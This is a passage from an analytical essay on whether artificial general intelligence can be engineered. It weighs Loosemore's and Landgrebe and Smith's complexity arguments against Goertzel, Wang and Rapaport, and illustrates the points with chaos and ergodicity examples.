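Loosemore replied that tuning can't fix a bad design. Suppose a program stores the statement "I like cats" with a truth value of 0.9, and that storing such numbers is what makes large systems break down. Perhaps the only systems that work calculate a truth value when somebody asks for it, using many connected symbols that have no truth values of their own. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 would never turn the first kind of program into the second. Ratcliff answered that in practice even the 0.9 would come from other facts, such as a remark about liking cats and a fondness for a cat called Rosemary. He added that nobody had shown whether either kind of system could grow into an AGI.

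Loosemore's point holds for any program that can change its settings but not its structure. It doesn't show that Novamente had the wrong structure, because his example only assumes that storing truth values is fatal.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

In 2008 Loosemore also predicted that if he was right and researchers ignored him, they would never come across clear evidence of their mistake. They would start new approaches and abandon them when progress stalled, do well in narrow areas without joining the results together, and conclude each time that the problem was harder than they had thought. He said this was just what had happened in the previous 50 years.

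Those 50 years are weak evidence for his view, just as they were for Deutsch's, because computers much weaker than a brain would have led to the same false starts even if he were wrong.

Loosemore thought nobody would ever be able to work out how likely the problem was, so researchers should assume the worst. That gives some of them a reason to try his method, but it gives little reason for all of them to give up their own, since his could fail too.

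Success would be more informative than failure. If a team stated what a mind must do, derived the parts from that statement and ended up with an AGI, Loosemore would be wrong. When he reposted his messages in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) added that the signs pointed overwhelmingly to a Bayesian AGI having to be complex, but that it "might not be the case", which he said would be extraordinarily interesting.

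If somebody builds an AGI in another way, the implications are less clear. Tangled mechanisms inside it would not count against Loosemore, since he expects them. But he also holds that people can't reach general intelligence by getting a small system to work and then extending and adjusting it. If successively larger versions of one design kept gaining abilities until they could do most of what people do, he would be wrong about that, even if nobody could explain how the largest version worked.

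The prediction about senseless mechanisms needs a different experiment, such as removing a capable system's parts one at a time. Loosemore would be supported if the system's abilities collapsed after the removal of a part that nobody could connect with any thought or skill, and no tidier replacement restored them. If a tidier version worked just as well, at least one workable mind would not need such a mechanism.

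## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the brain cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that complexity rules out every way of building a mind, not just the usual way, as Loosemore thought. Landgrebe founded a German company that sells narrow AI to insurers and other customers, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person, though they are optimistic about narrow AI.

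At the start of the book they give a simplified version of their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
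5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them in software, and an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare modelling the brain to building a perpetual motion machine, but they mainly mean that it is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. They attribute this to "a priori reasons of mathematics", not to shortcomings in data, computers or human brains.

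Landgrebe and Smith also give an example of something physics rules out, but they overstate it. They write that no swimming object can get anywhere in a very viscous fluid, citing the physicist Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem". The theorem only rules out swimming with a motion that looks the same played backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. Water is effectively that viscous for something as small as a bacterium, yet bacteria swim through it by turning corkscrew-shaped tails. Landgrebe and Smith treat a limit on one method as a limit on all methods, and Rapaport accuses them of a similar mistake about minds.

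### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a clock, which follow strict rules that let people predict them almost exactly. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, published in the journal Dialectica, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) describes the seven properties that they think make a system complex. The parts of a complex system come and go, and how they interact depends on what kind of parts they are. Several of the basic forces of physics act at once. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting, and its behaviour is chaotic. The system is also "driven" and not ergodic.

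A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all its possible states. Throwing one die 6,000 times gives about the same average as throwing 6,000 dice once. An example of a process that isn't ergodic starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles down, but it may settle near 80% in one urn and near 30% in another, so a long record of one urn is a poor guide to the others.

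The colour of the next ball drawn from the urn also depends on all the earlier draws, not just the last one or two. Landgrebe and Smith think complex systems depend on their past in this way, and call them "non-Markovian". They conclude that statistical models, which learn from samples of past behaviour, can't capture such systems. The worry is reasonable, since nobody can say in advance what proportion of red balls a new urn will settle at. But a few lines of code can simulate an urn, and the chance of drawing red next is the number of red balls divided by the total.

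A driven system has a steady supply of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium. A pan of water on a lit stove, for example, keeps churning until the heat is turned off, then cools to room temperature and stays there. The brain is a driven system because the blood constantly supplies it with fuel.

Simon doubts that the brain has all seven properties, because researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. Landgrebe and Smith have since said that any one of the properties is enough to make a system complex. By that standard the brain is almost certainly complex, but complexity is also less of an obstacle, because a pocket calculator can produce chaos.

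### Turbulence

One of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. They call it one of the simplest complex systems, but say that nobody can model it in a way that lets a computer calculate the flow.

Physicists have had equations for the flow of ordinary fluids since the nineteenth century. Turbulent flows are hard to calculate exactly because large swirls break up into smaller and smaller ones, and the calculation has to follow them all. A theory that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941 implies that making a flow ten times faster multiplies the number of points a computer must track by about 180. Landgrebe and Smith say that Kolmogorov's work raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but that researchers later gave up those hopes.

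The cost of these calculations is a serious practical obstacle, but unlike the halting problem, it becomes less of one as computers get faster.

Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence, and that the spread of electric currents through the brain resembles it. But blood flows smoothly in the brain's smallest vessels because they are so narrow. Even if there were turbulence everywhere in the brain, thinking might not depend on its details. For example, a person can do the same sum twice even though her blood never flows in exactly the same way.

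### Conversation

Landgrebe and Smith think that mastering language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. A good reply depends on who is speaking, what they said before, what both people know and what each wants at that moment. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no neural network could learn all this from examples, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy.

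The arithmetic is reasonable. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at every turn, four turns would allow a trillion conversations, and the galaxy has at most a few hundred billion stars. But the number of possible conversations doesn't show that conversation is impossible to learn. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a child who has practised on a few dozen sums can add any of them, because she has learned a rule.

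Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is that conversation keeps changing. They say people constantly invent words, jokes and situations, so there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". If so, a record of past conversations would be a poor guide to future ones.

People face the same changing language, yet they can still talk to each other. Landgrebe and Smith say this is because people share linguistic abilities and background knowledge, language itself narrows down what a speaker could mean, and speakers can draw on their own intentions. Rapaport asks why a program couldn't do the same, unless people have some mysterious ability that machines must lack.

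### What they say about language models

The book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings notes in *In Our Own Image* (2024). Her paper introduces *Symposium on Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, an issue of the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* in which Rapaport, Simon and others discussed the book and Landgrebe and Smith replied. Not all the contributors were critics. Emanuele Martinelli offered his own argument that AI is impossible, and Ragnar Fjelland thought that computers would not acquire general intelligence but might rule the world anyway.

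Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their reply that ChatGPT had changed nothing. They regard it as narrow AI, though with an unusually wide range, because it can respond only to prompts about things its training text covers. They describe a language model as a very long equation with billions of adjustable numbers, which computes the most likely continuation of a text. By their definitions, such a model is complicated but not complex.

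Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in the second edition and added a chapter on the limits of physics. They say the new edition shows that their arguments already apply to large language models. They describe AI systems as pieces of mathematics, which cannot think, feel or will. They also added a discussion of practical intelligence (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is true), which they say the AI community ignores.

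We can't tell what a language model can do from the fact that it is a very long equation. The claim that it can't handle anything new is more useful, because people can test it by giving a model problems that were not in its training text. The result depends on what counts as handling a new problem. Landgrebe and Smith use the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, on which an animal behaves intelligently if it suddenly does something appropriate, without trial and error, in a situation new to both it and its species. They think a foraging parrot can do this. But the definition excludes much human problem-solving, such as a mechanic trying one fix after another on an engine she has never seen.

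An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a finalist in the blog's contest, was unconvinced by Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The reviewer thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, but was unsure whether they would learn how people use language in context. The reviewer also described Landgrebe and Smith's conclusions as resting on "strong but leaky propositions".

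### Whether a better method could exist

Rapaport mainly objects to the premise that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system. He says Landgrebe and Smith give evidence only that nobody knows how to do it now.

Landgrebe and Smith's own wording supports him, since they write that it is impossible to model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". They point out that the standard neuroscience textbook has almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages, but this is evidence about the state of neuroscience rather than about what is possible. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling a complex system would take a revolution, and that leaders in the field, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have concluded that it will never come.

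Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that the revolution would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

A proof that something is mathematically impossible has to cover methods nobody has thought of, as the proof about the halting problem does. Rapaport finds no such argument in the book. Landgrebe and Smith go through the available types of model and argue that each one fails. Such a survey can easily miss something. They say there are three types of computable logic, but Rapaport names three more. One of these, relevance logic, had featured in some 40 years of AI research at the university where he and Smith both work.

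Rapaport finds nothing closer to a proof than Landgrebe and Smith's remark that even an approximate model must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this to be about how hard the calculation is, and replies that a problem can be hard in general and still have easy cases. But the remark seems to be about chaos, which would prevent anyone from forecasting exactly what a particular brain will do, but doesn't mean that the model would stop behaving like a brain.

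Landgrebe and Smith replied that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this limit almost certainly comes from the biological basis of human mathematical skill. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the book that the impossibility has nothing to do with shortcomings in human brains. If the limit comes from human biology, a good model might exist even though people can't find it, and the impossibility would be unlike that of solving the halting problem.

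Rapaport also points out that Landgrebe and Smith disagree with a textbook they rely on. They cite *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems*, by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, to support the claim that nobody can predict complex systems well enough for technology. But Thurner and his colleagues write that it is incorrect to say complex systems will never be understood, and they call such systems "algorithmic".

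Landgrebe and Smith answered that the textbook uses "algorithmic" for processes in nature, not for computer programs. They said these processes follow laws that people can't work out. They may be right about how the textbook uses the word, but that doesn't explain why Thurner and his colleagues expect people to understand complex systems.

### Whether an AGI has to copy the brain

Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers would have to emulate the human brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to somebody who says that the only way to get to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He thinks simulation, which only has to produce the same results, may be enough. Copying a brain might be one way to produce intelligence, but it isn't the goal of AI. There is also no standard brain to copy, and since people's abilities vary, a machine would only have to fall somewhere within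 the human range.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer also argues that the brain does much more than think, and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to reproduce to be intelligent. Regulating the heartbeat, for instance, may have little to do with doing algebra.

Landgrebe and Smith say they considered routes to AGI other than modelling the brain and rejected them. But their definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. That definition is based on results, so a machine that worked nothing like a brain could meet it.

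Landgrebe and Smith also reject artificial evolution as a route to general intelligence. They argue that nobody can engineer evolution because nobody has a mathematical model of how it works, and that the set of states a machine can be in is fixed from the start. However, farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without any model of evolution. A fixed set of states may not be much of a restriction either, since a memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than any process could visit.

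### How good a model has to be

Landgrebe and Smith say engineers would need a "synoptic and adequate" model, meaning roughly one that covers the whole system and predicts it accurately enough for the job. Whether anyone can build one depends on how much accuracy the job requires, and Landgrebe and Smith set a high standard. For self-driving cars, they want the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't meet that standard, and that a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do might be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that a conversation program might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people sometimes do both.

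Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to leave something out, because anyone who took everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. A hot-air balloonist, for example, doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing, and trying to find out would only distract her. If people can manage in a complex world with partial models, Rapaport sees no reason why an AGI couldn't.

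Simon makes a similar objection to an argument from an earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith, that an AGI would need adequate models of complex systems to cope with them as people do. He asks whether individuals do cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. If they do, they use flawed models, so flawed models are good enough. If they don't, an AGI doesn't have to either. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument is flawed and replied that they don't make it in the book.

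Landgrebe and Smith also denied that their case has anything to do with perfection, a term they said Rapaport uses 33 times. They claim that nobody has any idea how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence, however roughly. The correction is fair, but their claim is again about what people know now.

In their answer to Martinelli, Landgrebe and Smith accepted that physicists have found simplified models of nature that engineers can use, but said these are hard to find and cover only a tiny sample of the complex systems around us. If so, complexity alone doesn't make a useful model impossible, and they would have to show that the brain is not one of the exceptions.

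### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

Simon's main objection is that "emulation" can mean copying one particular thing or making another thing of the same type. Nobody can predict, to the minute and the square mile, when and where a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but people can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Someone hoping to live on as software might need a very exact copy of their own brain, but engineers building an AGI need only something of the right type. Simon adds that this type is "system that has human-level intelligence", not "system as complex as a human".

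Landgrebe and Smith could answer that nothing simpler than a human could be as intelligent. Simon doesn't think this is obvious, and he argues that software can be complex too. He says Conway's Game of Life arguably has all seven properties when viewed from inside the simulation. He finds several of them in neural networks during training, when the adjustable numbers keep changing, the process can get stuck at a poor solution, and small differences may lead to different outcomes. He also thinks neural organoids, which are programmable clusters of living brain cells, qualify as complex even if no software does.

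Landgrebe and Smith replied that the output of such programs resembles a complex system's only in some respects. They compared this to Penrose tiling, a pattern that never repeats even though a logic system can produce it. They said ChatGPT's output resembles a person's to some extent, but that doesn't make ChatGPT a complex system.

Loosemore used the Game of Life to explain what a complex system is, so his version of the complexity objection conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith's on one of the best-known examples. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that a program always remains a logic system, but they also accept that a logic system can produce some of the same results as a complex one. An AGI has to match what people can do, so the important question is how closely a logic system can reproduce a complex system's results.

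### Which premise carries the argument

The brain is almost certainly a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. It is also plausible that chaos alone prevents anyone from building a model that predicts in detail what a particular brain will do. But this rules out AGI only if engineers need such a model to build it.

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can engineer general intelligence. In their reply, they said that engineering something to meet given requirements takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. If that is true, and any machine as intelligent as a person would be too complex to predict, then nobody could engineer an AGI of any kind, whether or not it copied a brain. Landgrebe and Smith would then hardly need the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to build one.

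Some of their own examples count against the principle. They say that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car or aeroplane tyre, yet manufacturers make reliable tyres. They also say that engineers need some way to test a machine, though it doesn't have to be mathematical. Landgrebe has compared designing programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because people try different arrangements until one works. But he also considers AlphaFold one of the great achievements of human culture. He and Smith also remark that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children.

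Landgrebe and Smith would answer that having children isn't engineering, and that AlphaFold is narrow AI and does worse on proteins unlike those it was trained on. Both points are fair. But tyres and AlphaFold show that engineers can sometimes replace a predictive model with trial and testing, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that this approach must stop working before it produces general intelligence.

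The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's argument may really show that AI can't be made provably safe, since people build complex systems they don't understand "all the time". Loosemore similarly thinks that people might build a complex AGI but couldn't guarantee its behaviour.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that people must be able to predict a mind mathematically before they can build one. If that premise is false, somebody could still build an AGI even if the brain is as complex as Landgrebe and Smith say and impossible to model.

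## The case that general intelligence can be engineered

People already compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine fifteen years before Landgrebe and Smith did so in their book. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) complained that this comparison gave the field a bad reputation. They answered that well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, whereas AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible", and they called it "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

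If Pennachin and Goertzel are right, an AGI contradicts neither logic nor physics, as far as anyone knows. But that is no reason to expect someone to build one, since no known law forbids a bridge from Ireland to Canada either. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful" yet. To show that no undiscovered law rules out AGI, they would need something like Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation.

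Pennachin and Goertzel also didn't think engineering alone would be enough. They thought Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large effort in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, was doomed because it had no underlying theory of mind. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel (2012) similarly warned that a technical remedy can rarely correct a theoretical mistake. So Goertzel is closer to Deutsch than his comparison with painting suggests. He wants some idea of how the parts of a mind work together, though he doesn't ask for a theory of creativity before anyone starts building.

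### Wang and Goertzel's answers to common objections

Pei Wang, who designs AGI systems, and Goertzel also wrote the introduction to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the proceedings of a 2006 workshop. In it they answered eight objections, which Wang lists in his online guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*: that AGI is impossible, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems work better, that ordinary AI already includes AGI, that it is too early to work on AGI, and that AGI is hype, fruitless or dangerous.

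Neither creativity nor complexity has its own heading in this list, and most of the objections are about whether the research is worth doing. The objection about general intelligence is more relevant to this question. Wang and Goertzel replied that a system may need special knowledge for each subject and still learn all its subjects in the same general way. For example, a medical student who switches to law has to learn many new facts, but she can use the same general ability to learn them.

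They claimed only that an AGI would have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", not that it could solve every problem at once. Even this limited claim is too strong if taken literally, because no amount of experience would enable a program to solve the halting problem. Wang's guide also describes a more modest aim, which he associates with his own system, NARS. On that view, an AGI can *try* to solve any problem that somebody can represent to it.

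The proceedings also include Loosemore's paper, which raises the complexity objection. Goertzel, who edited the volume with Wang, had by then spent years working on a theory in which complexity explains creativity.

### The argument from evolution

The defenders' case has three main arguments. The first extends the reply to Deutsch about evolution:

1. Natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding it.
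2. Engineers can set up processes that also work by varying designs and keeping the better ones.
3. So engineers might produce general intelligence without understanding it first.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but it is difficult to get from them to the conclusion because natural selection had so many chances. Biologists estimate that about 10³⁰ single-celled organisms are alive at any time. If each divided only once a year, there would be about 4 × 10³⁹ divisions in four billion years. A computer that tested a billion designs a second would need more than 10²³ years to try as many.

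That comparison is probably too pessimistic, since most of those cells had nothing to do with intelligence, and engineers could select for it directly. We could instead count only our ancestors since they separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is 240,000 generations. If each generation had 50,000 individuals, only about 12 billion lived in total. But each trial would then be a whole life, including childhood, and the engineers would have to start with something as intelligent as an ape.

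We also can't tell from our own existence how lucky evolution was. If general intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would still find that it had evolved. They could conclude that it was possible, but not that repeating the process would probably succeed.

In his chapter in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Eric Baum argues that evolution's results work so well because evolution found compact programs for the problems that arose in nature. If a sufficiently short program solves enough problems of some kind, he reasons, it must be exploiting a simple structure behind them, and will therefore solve most new ones too. For example, a program that merely guessed would have one chance in 2²⁰⁰ of answering 200 yes-or-no questions correctly. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, so the chance that any of them would get every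 answer right by luck is less than one in 2⁹⁹.

This makes it less mysterious that a blind process produced minds that can handle new situations. But two of Baum's conclusions are less encouraging for engineers. He thinks human intelligence is not really general, because it depends on the structure of those particular problems. He also argues that no person or machine can construct a program for a new kind of problem without enough guidance to begin with. If so, evolution accumulated that guidance over an enormous number of lives without understanding anything, and engineers would have to get theirs from somewhere else.

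When Pennachin and Goertzel surveyed artificial evolution, they wrote that simulations of living things had produced interesting miniature organisms, but nothing close to an agent with much general intelligence. One of the more ambitious simulations, Tom Ray's Network Tierra, seemed to have stalled at simple many-celled creatures. The argument from evolution is therefore little help in estimating how long engineers would have to wait for an AGI.

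### The function and not the brain

The defenders' second argument, which Rapaport used against Landgrebe and Smith, is that what makes a machine an AGI is what it can do, so it doesn't have to work like a brain. Pennachin and Goertzel go a little further and say that it doesn't have to behave like a person either. They regard passing the Turing test as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, because a program without a human body could hardly be expected to talk convincingly about having the flu. People would also fail a test of passing for a computer, because they can't do arithmetic as fast as a pocket calculator.

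This works only if somebody can say which function the machine must have. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that contains Pennachin and Goertzel's survey, concedes that "general intelligence" is not fully well defined, though it adds that the term has a clear qualitative meaning. In his guide, Wang finds AGI projects aiming at five different things:

| What the project reproduces | Wang's example | The difficulty he sees |
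|---|---|---|
| The structure of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the cortex | Some biological details may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| Human behaviour | ChatGPT | The same is true of some psychological and social factors |
| The ability to solve hard practical problems | AlphaGo | No single problem defines intelligence, and special solutions don't carry over |
| A set of mental functions, such as memory and planning | Soar, a model of human problem-solving | The techniques are rigid and hard to combine |
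| A general principle of rational thought | AIXI | One theory may not explain everything about the mind |

Wang says the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. So engineers can't yet follow the instruction "reproduce the function". Wang also says that without agreement on what AGI is, any claim to have achieved it is only a personal opinion.

Pennachin and Goertzel offer a partial specification of an AGI, which should, among other things, solve problems in many fields, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem as it gains experience. Engineers can test the last ability without knowing the right answers beforehand. They could teach a machine one unfamiliar board game after another and count how many games it had to play before it could beat a beginner. If it needed 500 games the first time, 200 the second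 and 40 the third, it would be getting better at learning new games.

Deutsch would say that such a test leaves out the creation of new explanations, which is true of the board games. A longer list of tests might cover more of what people do, but it wouldn't provide a method for building a machine that passes them. The second argument removes one supposed requirement, copying the brain, but doesn't provide an alternative method.

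General intelligence may be a more modest goal than it sounds, because a machine could be much better at some kinds of problems than others and still match people. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that people are not all that general either. Most people estimate probabilities badly when a problem is abstract, but much better when the same problem is about a familiar social situation. For many other problems, they have to rely on slow methods such as mathematics.

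### Aiming for behaviour that emerges

The third argument accepts that a mind is a complex system:

1. An engineer can sometimes produce a type of overall behaviour without being able to predict it in detail.
2. General intelligence, including creativity, is overall behaviour of this type.
3. So an engineer who found the right parts and the right ways for them to interact could produce it without predicting each thing it did.

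Similarly, a baker who mixes flour, water and yeast knows that the dough will rise, though she can't predict where each bubble will form.

Goertzel's definition of a complex system in *Faces of Psychological Complexity* allows for engineered general intelligence, because he holds that people can understand such a system's behaviour through the properties that emerge from the interactions of its parts. He emphasises what people might still recognise and use in a complex system, whereas Loosemore, like Landgrebe and Smith, emphasises what nobody can derive about it.

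Goertzel applied the idea to minds in *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997). In his psynet model, a mind is a population of processes that recognise patterns, create new ones and transform one another. This activity produces attractors, which are states or cycles that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Goertzel thinks that thoughts, feelings and perceptions are attractors. His example is a man who finds his girlfriend beautiful, loves her and believes that she loves him. Each of these supports the other two, so together they are much more stable than three separate facts would be.

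In the book's last chapter, *On the Dynamics of Creativity*, Goertzel says new ideas come about in two ways. One resembles a genetic algorithm, a kind of artificial evolution in which candidates exchange parts. A program that evolved tunes this way might join the opening of one melody to the ending of another, change a note, and keep the result if it sounded good. The other is analogy, in which the mind moves from one idea to a related one. Elsewhere he mentions the inventor Nikola Tesla, who thought of electricity as a fluid.

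Goertzel suggests that very creative people have a "creative subself", a part of the personality that produces ideas with little interference. Other parts then criticise the ideas, and how often they should do so depends on the medium. An abstract painter can wait until the canvas is finished, but a mathematician has to check much sooner. Goertzel knew one who stopped about every 15 minutes to ask himself what he was accomplishing. Goertzel thinks the chemist Linus Pauling published a model of DNA with three strands instead of two partly because he had not criticised the idea enough.

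Goertzel also uses this theory to explain inspiration, which poets and scientists often describe as an idea arriving from outside them. He argues that a pattern emerges from a large part of the mind, while the conscious part takes in only some of the activity that produced it. He says nobody could predict such patterns from the system's equations. Others cite this unpredictability as a reason machines can't be creative, but for him it is how creativity works.

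Goertzel used the same theory to explain why the programs of the time were not creative. *From Complexity to Creativity* discusses BACON, a program by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that rediscovered a gas law from a table of measurements. It had rules such as "if one column goes up as another goes down, multiply them". Pressure rises as volume falls, so BACON multiplied the two. The product rose with temperature and with the quantity of gas, so it divided by each in turn and got a constant. Goertzel objected that most of a scientist's work is deciding what to measure, which somebody had already done for BACON. He thought a program would have to organise itself, and form a picture of itself from its own experience, before it could cope with an unfamiliar situation.

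The criticism of BACON is convincing, but the positive theory is much harder to assess. Much of the evidence in the chapter on creativity consists of famous people's descriptions of their inspirations, which would fit many other theories. Plenty of programs combine and mutate ideas without producing anything interesting, so these processes can't be enough by themselves. Goertzel acknowledged in 1997 that no program had shown even moderate creativity compared with people. He also argued that complexity science should be judged by whether its general patterns and tools help us understand particular systems, because reliable experiments on such systems are difficult. That standard may be reasonable for a psychologist, but an engineer needs to know whether a particular design will work. The baker can rely on past experience with dough, but engineers have no previous AGI to learn from.

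### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel later put more weight on what he calls cognitive synergy. Wang and Goertzel describe it as several processes interacting so that they actively aid one another in solving problems. Suppose a household robot has to plan ten actions and has ten options at each step, which makes ten billion possible plans. If its memory of similar jobs rules out all but two options at each step, only 1,024 plans are left, and a planning program that was ineffective alone becomes useful.

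Pennachin and Goertzel argue that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. This would explain why decades of good narrow AI had not added up to an AGI. They also reject the idea of connecting existing programs as separate modules. In their own project, they had to "reinvent" most of the ideas they borrowed so that the parts could work together.

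Synergy is worth looking for, but parts can also interfere with each other. If the robot's memory wrongly ruled out the only plan that worked, the planning program would do worse than it would without the memory. The idea is also hard to test, because when a half-built system does badly, its builders can always say the missing parts would have made it work. Not every defender thinks a mind needs many techniques. Wang, for example, prefers to start with a single one and extend it.

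### The record of Goertzel's project

Goertzel tried to put all this into practice in Novamente, which he and Pennachin thought had an "excellent chance" of becoming an AGI. In one experiment in the 2007 proceedings, researchers taught it to play fetch in a simulated world by repeatedly rewarding it for partial success. They used one of its reasoning components and a simple program for finding patterns in what it perceived, but left out other components, including its evolutionary learning. The experiment therefore showed what that reasoning component could do, but hardly tested synergy. Another chapter described how the system should behave in an Easter egg hunt once all its main parts existed.

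By 2012 Goertzel had a fuller design called CogPrime for OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) argued that a finished CogPrime would reach human-level general intelligence after modest experience in a sufficiently rich world. He called the argument qualitative, and the software contained only part of the design. He and his colleagues later began rebuilding OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon. Nearly two decades after the 2007 survey, none of these systems has become an AGI.

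An unfinished design can't show that the idea behind it is wrong, so this record doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible. It doesn't support Goertzel's theory either, and it is a reason to distrust confident forecasts from people building these systems. Pennachin and Goertzel themselves called researchers' intuitions about their own projects "highly chancy" and acknowledged that somebody might reach AGI by methods unrelated to any in their book.

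Around the same time, Goertzel predicted that research on AGI would revive within five to 15 years. It did, but mostly because of deep learning and then language models rather than designs like his. Wang remarks that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms, while the researchers who organised the early AGI meetings still haven't agreed on a goal or a technology.

### Which objections the case answers

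The argument about function directly counters Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers would have to emulate a brain. Evolution shows that general intelligence can arise without anybody understanding it first. But it doesn't counter Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineering requires a predictive model, since they can reply that natural selection isn't engineering.

The defenders mostly avoid Deutsch's and Loosemore's objections without refuting them. Deutsch may be right that nobody can specify creativity, and Loosemore may be right that an AGI would be complex, but Goertzel hopes creativity will emerge from that complexity. Lovelace's point about credit also still stands.

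The defenders' three arguments do not answer the objections of Penrose or of Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because no argument among the three shows that what people do is computable. If human understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, natural selection could have made use of that physics without understanding it. No program could then have the same function as the brain, and whatever emerged from a simulation would still be the result of a computation. The same reasoning applies if people rely on an ability that only living things have.

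## Whether building a complex system requires predicting it

A baker can make good bread without predicting where the bubbles will form. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a mind is different from bread, and that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if a mathematical model predicts what their machine will do. Whether they are right depends on how much of the machine's behaviour the model would have to predict. A very simple chaotic system is a good first example, because mathematicians know exactly which facts about it can be predicted.

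### What chaos prevents

As the calculator example showed, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) doubles a small error at each step, on average. If a forecaster knows the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰, which is like knowing the distance from London to New York to within about half a millimetre, the error after ten steps is still only about 10⁻⁷. After 33 steps it is about 0.86, nearly the whole range, and the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the starting number to ten more decimal places would gain only another 33 steps.

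Yet the forecaster can say how often x will be below 0.1. The trick is to write x as sin²(πy/2), where y is also between 0 and 1. The rule for y is then to double it and, if the result is more than 1, subtract it from 2. This stretches the range to twice its length and folds it in half. If many values of y start out evenly spread, they stay evenly spread, and in the long run a typical sequence spends equal time in equal stretches of y. Since x is below 0.1 whenever y is below (2/π) arcsin √0.1, or about 0.205, x spends about 20.5% of its time there. (A few starting numbers are exceptions. For example, 0.75 gives 0.75 forever.)

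An engineer could build a second system that behaves like this one without forecasting the first. She could use the same rule and start from almost any value. The two sequences would differ at nearly every step, but both would be below 0.1 about 20.5% of the time. They would also share patterns over time. In both, a value below 0.1 is followed by another half the time, and a value between 0.48 and 0.52 is always followed by one above 0.998 and then one below 0.007. Patterns like the last one are closer to what an engineer wants from a mind, which has to respond suitably to its circumstances as well as get its averages right.

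### Systems that do not average out

An important limit of the example is that its rule is ergodic, so one long run gives the same averages as many separate ones. Landgrebe and Smith say that minds are not like this. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they illustrate the difference with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everybody starts with £100, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p after 100 rounds. The average is about £13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts.

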